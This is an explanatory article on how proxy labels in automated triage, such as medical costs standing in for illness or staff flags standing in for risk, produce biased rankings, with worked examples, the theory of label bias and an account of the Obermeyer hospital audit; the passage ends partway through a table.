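# Proxy labels in automated triage: how the choice of what to predict changes who gets help

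## What a proxy label is and where triage systems use one

Triage means deciding the order in which people or cases get attention when they can't all get it at once. Emergency nurses do this with scales such as the Emergency Severity Index, which is widely used and runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). Nurses both under-triage patients, ranking them as less urgent than they are, and over-triage them, ranking them as more urgent. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reviews work by Sax and colleagues, who found such mistakes common across millions of visits.

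Hospitals, welfare offices, employment services and child protection agencies now use statistical models to help decide which cases to handle first. Developers fit a model to past cases so that it predicts some outcome, and staff work through new cases in the order of its predictions. An agency may want to rank cases by illness, danger to a child, or how much good a visit would do. This is the intended target, and agencies seldom have a measurement of it. Developers therefore train the model to predict something the database does contain, such as a bill or a past decision, which is called the proxy label. A simple rule that involves no training can also have a proxy label, if it ranks people by a recorded quantity in place of the intended target.

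### A list with a line across it

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, set out the usual arrangement formally. An agency wants to find the worst-off fraction β of a population and has the staff to look at a fraction α. A model gives everyone a score, software sorts the scores, and the agency takes people from the needy end until its places run out. The value of the system is the share of the worst-off whom it reaches:

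V = Pr(the agency selects the person | the person is among the worst-off β)

α and β need not match. An agency that wants to find the poorest 5% but can screen only 1% of the population will reach at most a fifth of them, however good its model. The budget sets the cut-off in such a system. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to German job seekers, with long-term unemployment as the outcome to predict, and capacity again sets the cut-off. Hiring more caseworkers would move it even if nobody's circumstances changed.

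People who fall below a triage system's cutoff often do not know it exists. The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scans incoming letters for signs that the writer is vulnerable and needs help quickly. Toth (2025) reported in *AI use for welfare system in doubt* that the department does not tell claimants about the scanner. In an internal assessment, the department judged that they "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative".

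### From a risk of harm to a red flag

DWP runs a second tool and has published enough about it for an outsider to follow each step from purpose to action. People on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, send their case managers about 2 million messages a month through an online journal. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a transparency record from October 2025, the tool's intended target is messages that may indicate a risk of harm, where contact from a case manager might help.

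No field in the database holds it, so DWP used a proxy label, the flags that specialist staff had put on messages under an older manual process that took more than 24 hours. The developers collected 53,635 flagged messages and a random sample of about 5.35 million others, trained a model on 80% of them and kept 20% for testing. The model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. Software searches each new message for certain words and phrases, applies a weight to each, and turns the result into a probability that the message is urgent. If the probability passes a threshold, the message appears in red on the dashboard of the case manager, who reads it and decides what to do.

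The flag is an unreliable label because the specialist staff did not consider every message and flagged only those that contained particular keywords. DWP acknowledges that urgent messages without those keywords may therefore be recorded as non-urgent. If a claimant described real danger indirectly, without using any of the keywords, the message went into the training data as non-urgent.

DWP reports a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% for the tool in 2024. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) explains the recall figure as meaning that the algorithm catches about four-fifths of the messages that should be flagged. That is right only if DWP tested the tool against actual risk, and DWP does not state what it tested against. If it used the old staff flags, the test counted the tool as correct whenever it passed over an urgent message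 with none of the keywords.

DWP's tool is a mild case because case managers still read every message and can add a flag that the model missed. Developers can also retrain the model on those corrections. A claimant whom the tool overlooks waits longer but still gets an answer. When a programme uses a model to choose 500 people from 5,000 candidates, no one reviews the candidates it passes over.

### Labels and inputs

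Writers on this subject use "proxy" in two senses. A proxy label is what a model predicts, while a proxy input is information fed into the model that tracks something else, as a postcode tracks race. The proxies in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026), for example, are inputs, namely details in a patient's record that shift a language model's urgency score.

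Criminal risk assessment can involve both a proxy label and a proxy input. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether that person will offend again. The data record only whether police arrested the person again, so arrest is the proxy label. The defendant's neighbourhood, which is correlated with how heavily police patrol it, is a proxy input. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show how using both can make predictions of offending worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences there to be arrested the same number of times. Yet that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood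 to the model will therefore improve its predictions of arrest but worsen its predictions of offending, and the developer won't see the second effect because the data record only arrests.

Deleting a suspicious input, then, does not repair a bad label, although in this example it would limit the damage.

The damage in all these cases comes from label bias, a gap between proxy label and intended target that differs systematically between kinds of people. Some papers use the term more widely; *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) applies it to any systematic divergence between the two. The narrower sense is the useful one for triage, since an error of the same size for everybody doesn't change the order of the list. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) look at a model that uses age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index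 to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. When they count blood tests as well as diagnoses, the model's scores are too low for every group, and furthest below the truth for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The scores therefore lack calibration by group, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. They would probably have looked calibrated against diagnoses alone, since the model had race and ethnicity among its inputs and could fit each group's diagnosis rate.

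### Money, official actions and wording

Competent people choose such labels mostly because the data already exist. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in health care and education about how they choose an outcome to predict. The participants began with whatever data they had and adjusted the outcome until it was good enough. They were much stricter about accuracy than about validity (whether the outcome captured the concept they cared about). One required an AUC of at least 0.7. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Another wanted to predict complications of diabetes and switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict, even though some of the model's inputs were close to the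 definition of the new outcome. That participant was demonstrating a method and would have worried more about a clinical tool. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, but the incentive to favor accuracy is plausible because accuracy, unlike validity, can be reported as a single number.

Spending is the most convenient proxy for illness. Insurers and hospitals already record what each patient costs for billing, so they have a figure for every patient in the same unit at no extra expense. Spending also tracks illness reasonably well among people who can get care. Where access is unequal, however, it reflects access as well as illness. For this reason, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

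A second family of proxy labels consists of an institution's own recorded actions, such as an arrest, a diagnosis, a staff flag or the removal of a child. Agencies already keep dated records of these actions, and managers tend to accept their own past decisions as a standard. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list several such labels among the eight prominent systems they examined. Facebook's suicide-risk tool predicts whether someone was assessed as high risk, and an early version of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicted foster placement or repeated referrals instead of maltreatment. These records depend on both the person's situation and whether an official was looking.

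The outcome is often missing for people whom no official looked at, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that foster placement appears in the data only for reports that an agency screened in, meaning it opened an investigation. One of the fifteen interviewed data scientists had the same problem with a model for coeliac disease. The model predicted test results well, but doctors had ordered tests only for patients who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The team could not solve this problem and dropped the project.

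The last family is language. Messages and letters arrive as text, so software can search them for urgency keywords, measure their length or estimate their sentiment without asking the senders for more information. The Universal Credit tool combines this family with the previous one. Its inputs are words, its labels are staff actions, and keywords determined which messages staff considered. DWP's letter scanner relies on wording more directly. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, another DWP transparency record from 2025, describes how the department uses a general-purpose language model called BART, which turns each theme, such as domestic abuse or self-harm, into a short statement and estimates whether the letter implies it. The scanner processes about 25,000 documents a day. Before launch, the developers tested it on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples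 and two redacted real letters. Staff then reviewed its output daily. These checks would reveal little about people who are in trouble but do not write as if they are. Patients' writing style can similarly affect their place in a clinic's queue.

### Why the error is silent

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues divide building a model into two steps. The developer first chooses a recorded outcome, Y, to stand for the intended target, Y\*, and then trains a model to predict Y. The developer then tests the model by comparing its predictions with outcomes in cases held back from training. Because those cases also record Y but not Y\*, the comparison tests only the second step, and a model can score very well even if Y is a poor proxy for Y\*. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this makes bias from mismeasured proxies harder to detect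 than other kinds.

Monitoring a live system does not necessarily show how many cases it misses. DWP tracks the accuracy and precision of its journal tool on a dashboard and can retrain the model if either becomes unacceptable. Precision is the share of flagged messages that deserved the flag, so missed messages do not affect it. Missed messages do lower accuracy, but only slightly. On the sample DWP used for development, a model that never flagged anything would have been 99% accurate.

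Over-triage partly corrects itself, because a case manager who opens a red message and finds a routine question about a payment date can see that the tool was wrong and remove the flag. Under-triage has no equivalent. To complain about a low score, a person would have to know that a ranking existed, that it had placed them low, and that people in less need had gone ahead of them. DWP lists no appeal route for either tool; its stated reason for the letter scanner is that the output does not affect anyone's award. If harm follows, the institution sees a hospital admission or a new referral, with nothing in the record to connect it to a score from months earlier.

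### Predicting the right thing badly

Many triage tools fail for a more ordinary reason, which is that they predict their target poorly. In 2017 the health software company Epic released a model to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 in 2021, as Wang and colleagues recount, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. The contrast with a proxy label is not perfectly clean, because sepsis is a diagnosis too. But hospitals do find out which of their patients develop sepsis, so researchers could compare the predictions with something close to what the doctors cared about, and the AUC, the statistic Epic had advertised, revealed the failure.

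Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues deal with this kind of failure. Their model assumes that the outcome is the right one to predict, and estimates how much is lost when the prediction is weak. Suppose that outcomes and errors follow normal distributions, and that the agency wants to reach the worst-off fifth of the population and can see a fifth of the population. Suppose also that the model explains a quarter of the variation in outcomes, slightly more than the roughly 20% they take as typical of current systems. Their formula then gives a V of about 0.44, so more than half of the people in greatest need miss out through inaccuracy alone. This is a serious loss, but better data would reduce it, down to zero for a perfect model.

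When the label is wrong, better data bring the ranking closer to the proxy, but whether that also brings it closer to need depends on how the proxy and need are related. Adding capacity is safer, because an agency that can see everyone doesn't need a ranking. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find that, before costs are considered, adding capacity usually helps more than improving prediction even when the label is right, except where the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in what it predicts.

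*Ground(less) Truth* recommends the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues devised, for telling the two failures apart. The test is to imagine an oracle that predicts the proxy label perfectly and ask what problems would remain. For a sepsis alarm, the main remaining concern is whether doctors respond in time. An oracle trained on the old flags for the Universal Credit journal would match them with 100% precision and recall, but it would still miss a claimant in danger who used none of the keywords.

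## The statistics: how an accurately predicted proxy still picks the wrong people

Suppose N is a person's need, Y is the proxy label, and X is the set of inputs available to the model. (Guerdan and colleagues write Y\* for N.) Developers commonly train a model to minimize its average squared error on Y. The prediction that does this is the average of Y among people with the same inputs, written E[Y | X]. A real model only approximates that average, though more data usually bring it closer. An agency that wanted to rank by need would use E[N | X] instead. For triage, the two averages can differ as long as they put people in the same order.

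Sorting people by a predicted proxy also sorts them by need if the proxy rises with need in the same way for everyone. Suppose that people with need N have an average proxy value of f(N), that f always rises with N, and that nothing else about a person changes f. If the inputs X determine N exactly, the predicted value of the proxy Y is f(N), and sorting by it sorts by need. Usually the inputs indicate N only roughly. It then also helps if f is a straight line, f(N) = a + bN with b above zero, because E[Y | X] = a + b·E[N | X], so sorting by the predicted proxy sorts by expected need.

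A curved link can upset the order even when it is the same for everyone. Say that cost rises with the square of the number of illnesses. A patient who certainly has three illnesses scores 9. A patient with an even chance of none or five has 2.5 on average but scores 12.5, and goes first. (If need is a yes-or-no matter, such as having a disease, N takes only two values and this problem disappears.)

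The requirement that the link between proxy and need be the same for everyone causes more trouble in practice. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, express it as a conditional independence: among people with the same need, the proxy must not depend on group. This version suits a proxy that results from need, as medical bills result from illness. For a proxy that leads to need, as rent arrears lead to homelessness, they reverse the condition, so that among people with the same proxy value, need must not depend on group.

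### Two hundred patients and sixty places

Take two groups, A and B, of 100 patients each. In both groups 20 patients have one illness, 20 have two, and so on up to five. A year's care costs $2,000 per illness in group A and $1,400 in group B, perhaps because people in B live further from a clinic and go less often. A care programme has 60 places, and the hospital's model predicts every patient's cost to the dollar. Sorting by predicted cost gives this list, with 20 patients in each row:

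| Group | Illnesses | Cost | Places used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $10,000 | 20 |
| A | 4 | $8,000 | 40 |
| B | 5 | $7,000 | 60 |
| A | 3 | $6,000 | 80 |
| B | 4 | $5,600 | 100 |
| B | 3 | $4,200 | 120 |
| A | 2 | $4,000 | 140 |
| B | 2 | $2,800 | 160 |
| A | 1 | $2,000 | 180 |
| B | 1 | $1,400 | 200 |

The programme fills at the end of the third row, with 40 patients from A and 20 from B. A patients with four illnesses rank ahead of B patients with five. If the hospital ranked by number of illnesses, it would take all 40 patients with five illnesses and have 20 places left for the 40 patients with four. Splitting those 20 places evenly between A and B would give each group 30 places in total.

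With 60 places, the harm is milder than the order of the list suggests. Both methods admit everyone with five illnesses and 20 people with four, so the patients they admit have the same total number of illnesses. They differ only in that ranking by cost gives all 20 of the places for people with four illnesses to group A. A smaller or larger programme would do worse. With 40 places, ranking by cost fills the programme from group A and leaves out all 20 of the B patients with five illnesses. With 80, A patients with three illnesses take places from B patients with four.

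In the 40-place case, the hospital reaches half of the sickest fifth, so V is 0.5. A perfect prediction of the wrong label therefore does only slightly better here than a weak prediction of the right one, for which the formula of Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues gave about 0.44. The comparison is rough because the two calculations assume different distributions.

Testing the model against cost could not reveal any of this, because it predicts cost without error and its scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. Even a test against illness could miss it. Across the 200 patients, the rank correlation between cost and number of illnesses is 0.94. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical decision-support systems before launch, requires a rank correlation of at least 0.70 between scores and clinical need, so cost would pass easily. The framework also limits how far any subgroup's scores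 may depart from its average need, and a check of that kind is needed here.

A single cut-off on cost sets different cut-offs on need for patients from A and B. With 60 places, the cost cut-off falls between $6,000 and $7,000, which a patient from A reaches with four illnesses and a patient from B with five. Mhasawade and colleagues treat such unequal implicit thresholds as what a biased proxy means in practice.

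### Five sources of bias

Unequal cost per illness is a case of outcome measurement error, one of the five sources of "target variable bias" that Guerdan and colleagues distinguish. Reported losses from natural hazards are another example. According to *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026), they depend on institutions' accounting practices and on how large a loss must be to enter the database. An agency that sent help in order of recorded losses would therefore be ranking regions partly by how their losses were recorded.

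The harm from such error depends on its form. If clerks miss a third of true emergencies regardless of who is calling, the model's probabilities are too low, but it still ranks callers in the right order. The ranking goes wrong when the share they miss varies with something about the caller. Guerdan and colleagues call this feature-dependent error.

The other four sources matter only where an agency's decisions affect the outcomes it later learns from. This is true of most triage, because the purpose of prioritizing someone is to change what happens to them.

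Intervention effects are the clearest case. Suppose a hospital sends a nurse to visit frail patients after discharge, and the visits cut their one-month readmission rate from 50% to 25%. Sturdier patients, who get no visits, are readmitted 30% of the time. A model trained on these readmissions will rank the frail patients as lower risk than the sturdier ones, and if the hospital follows it, the nurse will visit the wrong patients. The hospital needs to predict each patient's risk without a visit, but it has no record of that for patients who were visited.

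Selection bias means the people in the data differ systematically from the people the model will rank. If a city's outreach workers have mostly visited shelters in the centre, their files contain few records of people who sleep in cars on the outskirts, and the predictions of a model trained on those files will probably be inaccurate for those people.

Confounding occurs when an unrecorded factor influences both the decision and the outcome. A nurse sees that a patient is grey and sweating, sends the patient straight to treatment, and doesn't write down why. Patients treated for this reason die more often than untreated patients with identical records, so an analyst who compares the two groups will underestimate the treatment's benefit. Standard methods for correcting intervention effects rely on the record containing whatever drove the decision, which is missing here.

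That leaves selective labels. A hospital finds out whether a patient has a blocked coronary artery only if a doctor orders an invasive test.

### Labels for tested patients only

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that selective labels can reverse a model's ranking of patients, not just make the model less reliable for untested people. The paper studies models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, to find acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms of the syndrome change the ECG, and others can leave it looking normal. Doctors who see a normal ECG may still order catheterisation, in which they thread a tube into the coronary arteries, if the symptoms or a blood test worry them, but the model has only the ECG.

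An invented example shows how the reversal happens. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have disease that the ECG doesn't show. Doctors test 90 of them because of their symptoms, along with 45 of the 900 healthy patients, so 90 of the 135 tested patients (67%) are ill. Of another 1,000 patients, with abnormal ECGs, suppose 400 are ill and doctors test 90% of both the ill and the healthy, so 40% of those tested are ill. A model trained on tested patients will predict higher risk for patients with normal ECGs, which is correct among tested patients. But among untested patients, about 1% of those with normal ECGs are ill (10 of 865), compared with 40% of those with abnormal ECGs (40 of 100).

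Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in emergency department records from an urban teaching hospital. They trained three ECG models on catheterised patients to predict whether doctors would insert a stent or perform bypass surgery within ten days. The models had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.77 on such patients. The 65,854 visits without catheterisation or a stress test had no such label, so the researchers checked the scores against major cardiac events in the next 30 days. The AUCs fell to between 0.38 and 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

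The change of outcome might explain part of that fall, since a cardiac event is only a rough sign that doctors missed something. In a further experiment, the outcome stayed the same and the training label varied, so a change of outcome cannot explain the results. The researchers trained separate models on different forms of the syndrome, using patients in Chongqing who had all had an invasive test, and applied them to the untested American patients. Models trained on three kinds of heart attack had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71. One trained on unstable angina, which may not show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.31. Cardiac events followed 34% of visits in the lowest tenth of its scores and 6% in the highest tenth, so a hospital that used this model to choose whom to test would start with some of its lowest-risk patients.

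In the simulations, the ranking reversed only when doctors tested selectively and the label included disease that the inputs cannot show. When testing was fully targeted, the reversal began once this hidden disease made up about 35–40% of all cases. Unstable angina, which an ECG may not show, is therefore a poor training label for an ECG model, even though it is a valid diagnosis.

### Last year's places in this year's data

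Guerdan and colleagues describe a single round of decisions, but agencies retrain their models, and the new labels then depend on whom the old model prioritized.

Suppose the programme at the hospital with 60 places cures one illness in every patient it enrols and adds $3,000 to that patient's bill, while nobody else's health changes. The A patients who had five illnesses now have four and cost $11,000, and those who had four now have three and cost $9,000. The B patients who had five now have four and cost $8,600. Nobody outside the programme costs more than $6,000, so a ranking by the new costs picks the same 60 people. Yet exactly 60 patients now have four illnesses, and 40 of them are in group B. Ranking by illness would therefore give B 40 places and A 20, the reverse of the split under the cost ranking.

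The loop can also run the other way. If the label is a bad outcome that the programme prevents, such as readmission, the people it helps look safe. They drop down the list, lose their places in the programme and may get worse again.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) classifies loops of this kind. In a sampling loop, each round of decisions yields less data about some population, which in extreme cases disappears from the training set. In a self-fulfilling loop, the decision brings about the predicted outcome. For example, doctors who expect a patient to die may give supportive treatment instead of life-saving care, and the patient dies. That death counts as a correct prediction, so the harm a model does can raise its measured accuracy.

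### When more inputs make the ranking worse

A developer who learns that a model misses people may try giving it more information. In Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024), Julian Nyarko described the usual reasoning: "Let's just give the model access to as much data as possible." Nyarko, Zanger-Tishler and Goel worked out a general theorem for when this backfires, and the example of arrests and policing is one case of it.

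Let Z be an extra input, and let Ŷ = E[Y | X, Z] be the prediction of the proxy that uses it. The theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, slightly rearranged, gives the change in mean squared error, measured against need, when a developer adds Z:

error with Z − error without Z = E[Var(Ŷ | X)] − 2·E[Cov(Ŷ, N | X)]

Among people who look the same on the old inputs, adding Z spreads the predictions out. The first term is the size of that spread, and it always increases the error in predicting need. The covariance term reduces the error when the predictions move in the direction of need. If the movement is unrelated to need or in the opposite direction, adding Z makes the predictions of need worse.

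When Z is a single input that enters the prediction linearly, the formula gives a sign condition. A developer should leave Z out if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, its correlations with the proxy and with need have opposite signs or its correlation with need is zero. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a weak input with the right sign can still do damage. To be worth including, an input must shift need by more than half as much as it shifts the proxy, with both in the same units.

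None of this applies when the proxy is need plus random noise unrelated to the inputs. For that case, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra inputs cannot increase the expected error, so the usual advice to include more inputs holds.

In the example of the 200 patients, a model given each patient's number of illnesses and group predicts cost perfectly and gives group A 40 places and group B 20. If the hospital hides the group, the model's best prediction is $1,700 per illness for everyone. Its prediction for each of the sickest patients is then off by $1,500, but it ranks everyone exactly by number of illnesses.

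Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the health data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, a synthetic copy of the real records. They compared two models that predicted future medical costs. The complex model used 150 predictors, including demographics and past spending, while the simple one used 128, all about the patient's current health. For each model, the researchers counted how many of the patients it would enrol had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The simple model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

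The theorem concerns squared error and doesn't directly cover places in a programme, so it is useful to see the effect in enrolment too. But the test added all 22 extra predictors at once, so it doesn't show which of them made the results worse. It also uses a count of chronic diseases to measure need, and that count is itself a proxy.

Mhasawade and colleagues tested the effect of one of those inputs, race, on the same released data. When their model predicted cost without race, White patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score, which looks like a bias against White patients. Adding race closed that gap at the score where the real programme began to consider patients for enrolment. But it also widened the gap in chronic conditions, with Black patients sicker at a given score than before. An auditor with only the cost data would have taken the change for an improvement.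 A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) had a similar result. When group membership affected only the recorded outcome, leaving it out of the model reduced the bias, while most fairness constraints failed because they relied on the biased record.

Leaving out group or neighbourhood is not always the right choice. Checking the sign condition requires the correlation between an input and true need, which an agency normally can't compute. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used real rearrest data for 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county and simulated unrecorded offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out how heavily an area was policed improved predictions of offending when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offend less than others of the same age and arrest record. It made predictions worse when they assumed a strong enough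 relationship in the opposite direction. The rearrest data alone could not show which assumption was right.

### Modelling the error

A measurement model tries to describe the measurement error and correct for it, rather than work around it by dropping an input. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, treat need as an unobserved quantity, model how it produces the record, and estimate need and that relationship together.

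The practical example is diabetes, where the proxy is a diagnosis. An earlier study had estimated that 29% of American diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. The simplest correction is to scale up the number of diagnoses to account for the missed cases. If 10 of 100 uninsured people have a diagnosis, about 14 probably have the disease. With the same number of diagnoses among 100 insured people, the estimate is about 12. The model applies the same logic to individuals. Each person has a hidden severity that depends on the inputs. A person with severity above zero is diabetic, but a doctor diagnoses the disease only if severity passes a second threshold, which is above zero and is higher for the uninsured. A small random term allows for people who are slow to see a doctor.

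Mikhaeil and colleagues checked the results against a national health survey that measured blood sugar and asked about diagnoses. Ordinary regression on diagnoses underestimated the risk for both insured and uninsured people, and adding insurance status as an input made its predictions worse, as the theory of added inputs would suggest. The measurement model also used insurance status, but it was well calibrated for both groups. An input that makes predictions worse in a model of the proxy can be useful once the model includes how the proxy arises.

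The correction depends on assumptions that diagnosis data cannot check. The thresholds came from outside that data, and were available only because researchers had tested people's blood whether or not they had a diagnosis. The model also assumes that nobody has a false diagnosis. In a simulated version of the arrest example, Mikhaeil and colleagues' model was nearly as accurate as one trained on true offending, but they had centred its assumptions about policing, offending and arrest on the values used to generate the data. When they set the relationship between neighbourhood and behaviour wrongly, the predictions again erred systematically by neighbourhood. Nobody knows the right value for real crime, so the model is more useful there for sensitivity analysis, in which an agency varies the unknown value and sees how much the ranking changes. Such models may also require data on race or another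 protected characteristic, which can conflict with anti-discrimination law.

Researchers who have several proxies for the same need can do without outside estimates of the error. In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) used the released health data and treated cost, chronic conditions, blood pressure and five other measures as signs of one hidden quantity, health. Evening out the scores on cost alone only slightly reduced the racial gap in chronic conditions, but ranking by estimated health nearly removed it. The test is partly circular, because the count of chronic conditions was one of the eight measures that defined health.

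This method assumes that the proxies are independent of one another once health is fixed, an assumption that fails if they share a cause other than health. For example, people who rarely see a doctor have low bills and few recorded diagnoses, so a model that assumes independence will overestimate their health. Boeschoten and colleagues let individual proxies differ by race, and estimated that at equal health White patients cost 22% more than Black patients. They also found a strong racial difference in the number of chronic conditions. This casts some doubt on studies that use that number as the true measure of need, including the test of 128 against 150 predictors.

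The 22% gap is also much smaller than the 43% by which costs in group A exceeded costs in group B. A 22% gap in the hospital example would put patients in the correct order except for ties, because five illnesses at about $1,640 each still cost more than four at $2,000. But real patients' health can differ by less than one whole illness, so a smaller gap can still put some of them in the wrong order.

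Other repairs rest on different assumptions. Methods for noisy labels require knowing or estimating how often the record is wrong in each group. De-Arteaga and colleagues (included in Guerdan and colleagues' survey of methods) replace the recorded outcome with the experts' decision wherever experts decide consistently. This works only if the experts are right in those cases, and any prejudice they all share would carry over into the label.

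A common remedy for selective labels is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, weights based on the model's own inputs did not prevent the reversal, but weights based on the true probability of testing did. Computing that probability required clinical information that the model lacked. Hospitals may have some of that information in their notes, but not all of it.

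Sometimes no one can ever observe the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have a recovery outcome. It proposes evaluating predictions as usual for patients whose outcome is certain and, for the rest, comparing predictions with experts' guesses about what would have happened. Those guesses are imperfect, which limits how reliable the comparison is.

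Checking a model against several recorded outcomes takes fewer resources than any of these methods, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) counts agreement across them as evidence that an evaluation is valid. That evidence is weak if the outcomes share a bias. *RISED* therefore requires that the measure of need used in an audit not derive from the training label, that it come from outside the data that feed the model, and that a clinician could defend it as tracking need rather than use of services. Mhasawade and colleagues likewise need at least one unbiased proxy to identify a biased one.

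Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the intended target for a subset of people when measuring it for everyone would cost too much. Even a subset too small to train a model on can help a developer decide which inputs to leave out.

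## An audit from inside: health costs used in place of illness

An outsider who suspects that a triage system uses a bad label can seldom prove it, because proof requires the system's scores, the label they are meant to predict and a separate record of need, all for the same people. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained all three from a large American academic hospital for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Another hospital could repeat most of their analysis with data it already holds.

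The hospital ran a care management programme, which gives patients with complex health needs extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the hospital used a commercial algorithm to find candidates. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs, costs) to predict their total medical spending the next year. It did not use race. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply similar tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

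The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received some background from the patients' records and considered whether the programme would help them.

The sample covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Each patient counted once for every year in the data, giving 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. All the patients had insurance, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people.

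### One score, two calibration checks

The audit tested the score's calibration by group, first against cost and then against illness. The researchers sorted patients into bands by score and compared the averages for Black and White patients within each band over the year that the score was meant to predict. They measured illness mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, taken from diagnosis codes, but also used blood pressure readings and laboratory results.

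A buyer who checked only the algorithm's cost predictions would have had no reason to object, because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

The score failed as a measure of illness, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic enrolment began, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at a given score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers calculated from earlier trials and long-term studies that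 gaps of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar.

The programme could have distorted the comparison by improving the health of the people it enrolled (an intervention effect). The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

### Why the costs matched and the illnesses did not

Black patients cost the health system less than White patients who were equally ill. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between those with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

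Given that gap, each result follows from the other, as in the example of the 200 patients. Black and White patients with the same score have about the same health costs, so the Black patients must be sicker.

The paper suggests several reasons for the spending gap. Insured patients may still live far from a clinic, lack transport, or be unable to get time off work or find childcare. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust the health system less. In one trial that assigned Black patients to doctors at random, those with a Black doctor took up more preventive care. The hospital's data can't show how much each reason contributes, but the audit doesn't depend on that information.

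An audit that compared only average scores or costs would have missed the problem. Black patients in the sample had a slightly higher average score than White patients (52nd percentile against 50th) and cost more per year ($8,442 against $7,540). They were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2.

### What the 46.5% measures

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. To show how the bias affected who got places, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap in illness. They compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

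The 46.5% figure is best read as a measure of how large the gap at the cut-off was. It is too high to be a forecast of what a better algorithm would do, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance. The simulation also replaced only White patients with Black ones, so a very sick White patient below the cut-off never gained a place.

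### Changing the label

The relabelling experiments give a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. They trained each one without using race, on two-thirds of the data, and tested it on the remaining third. One model predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

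| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
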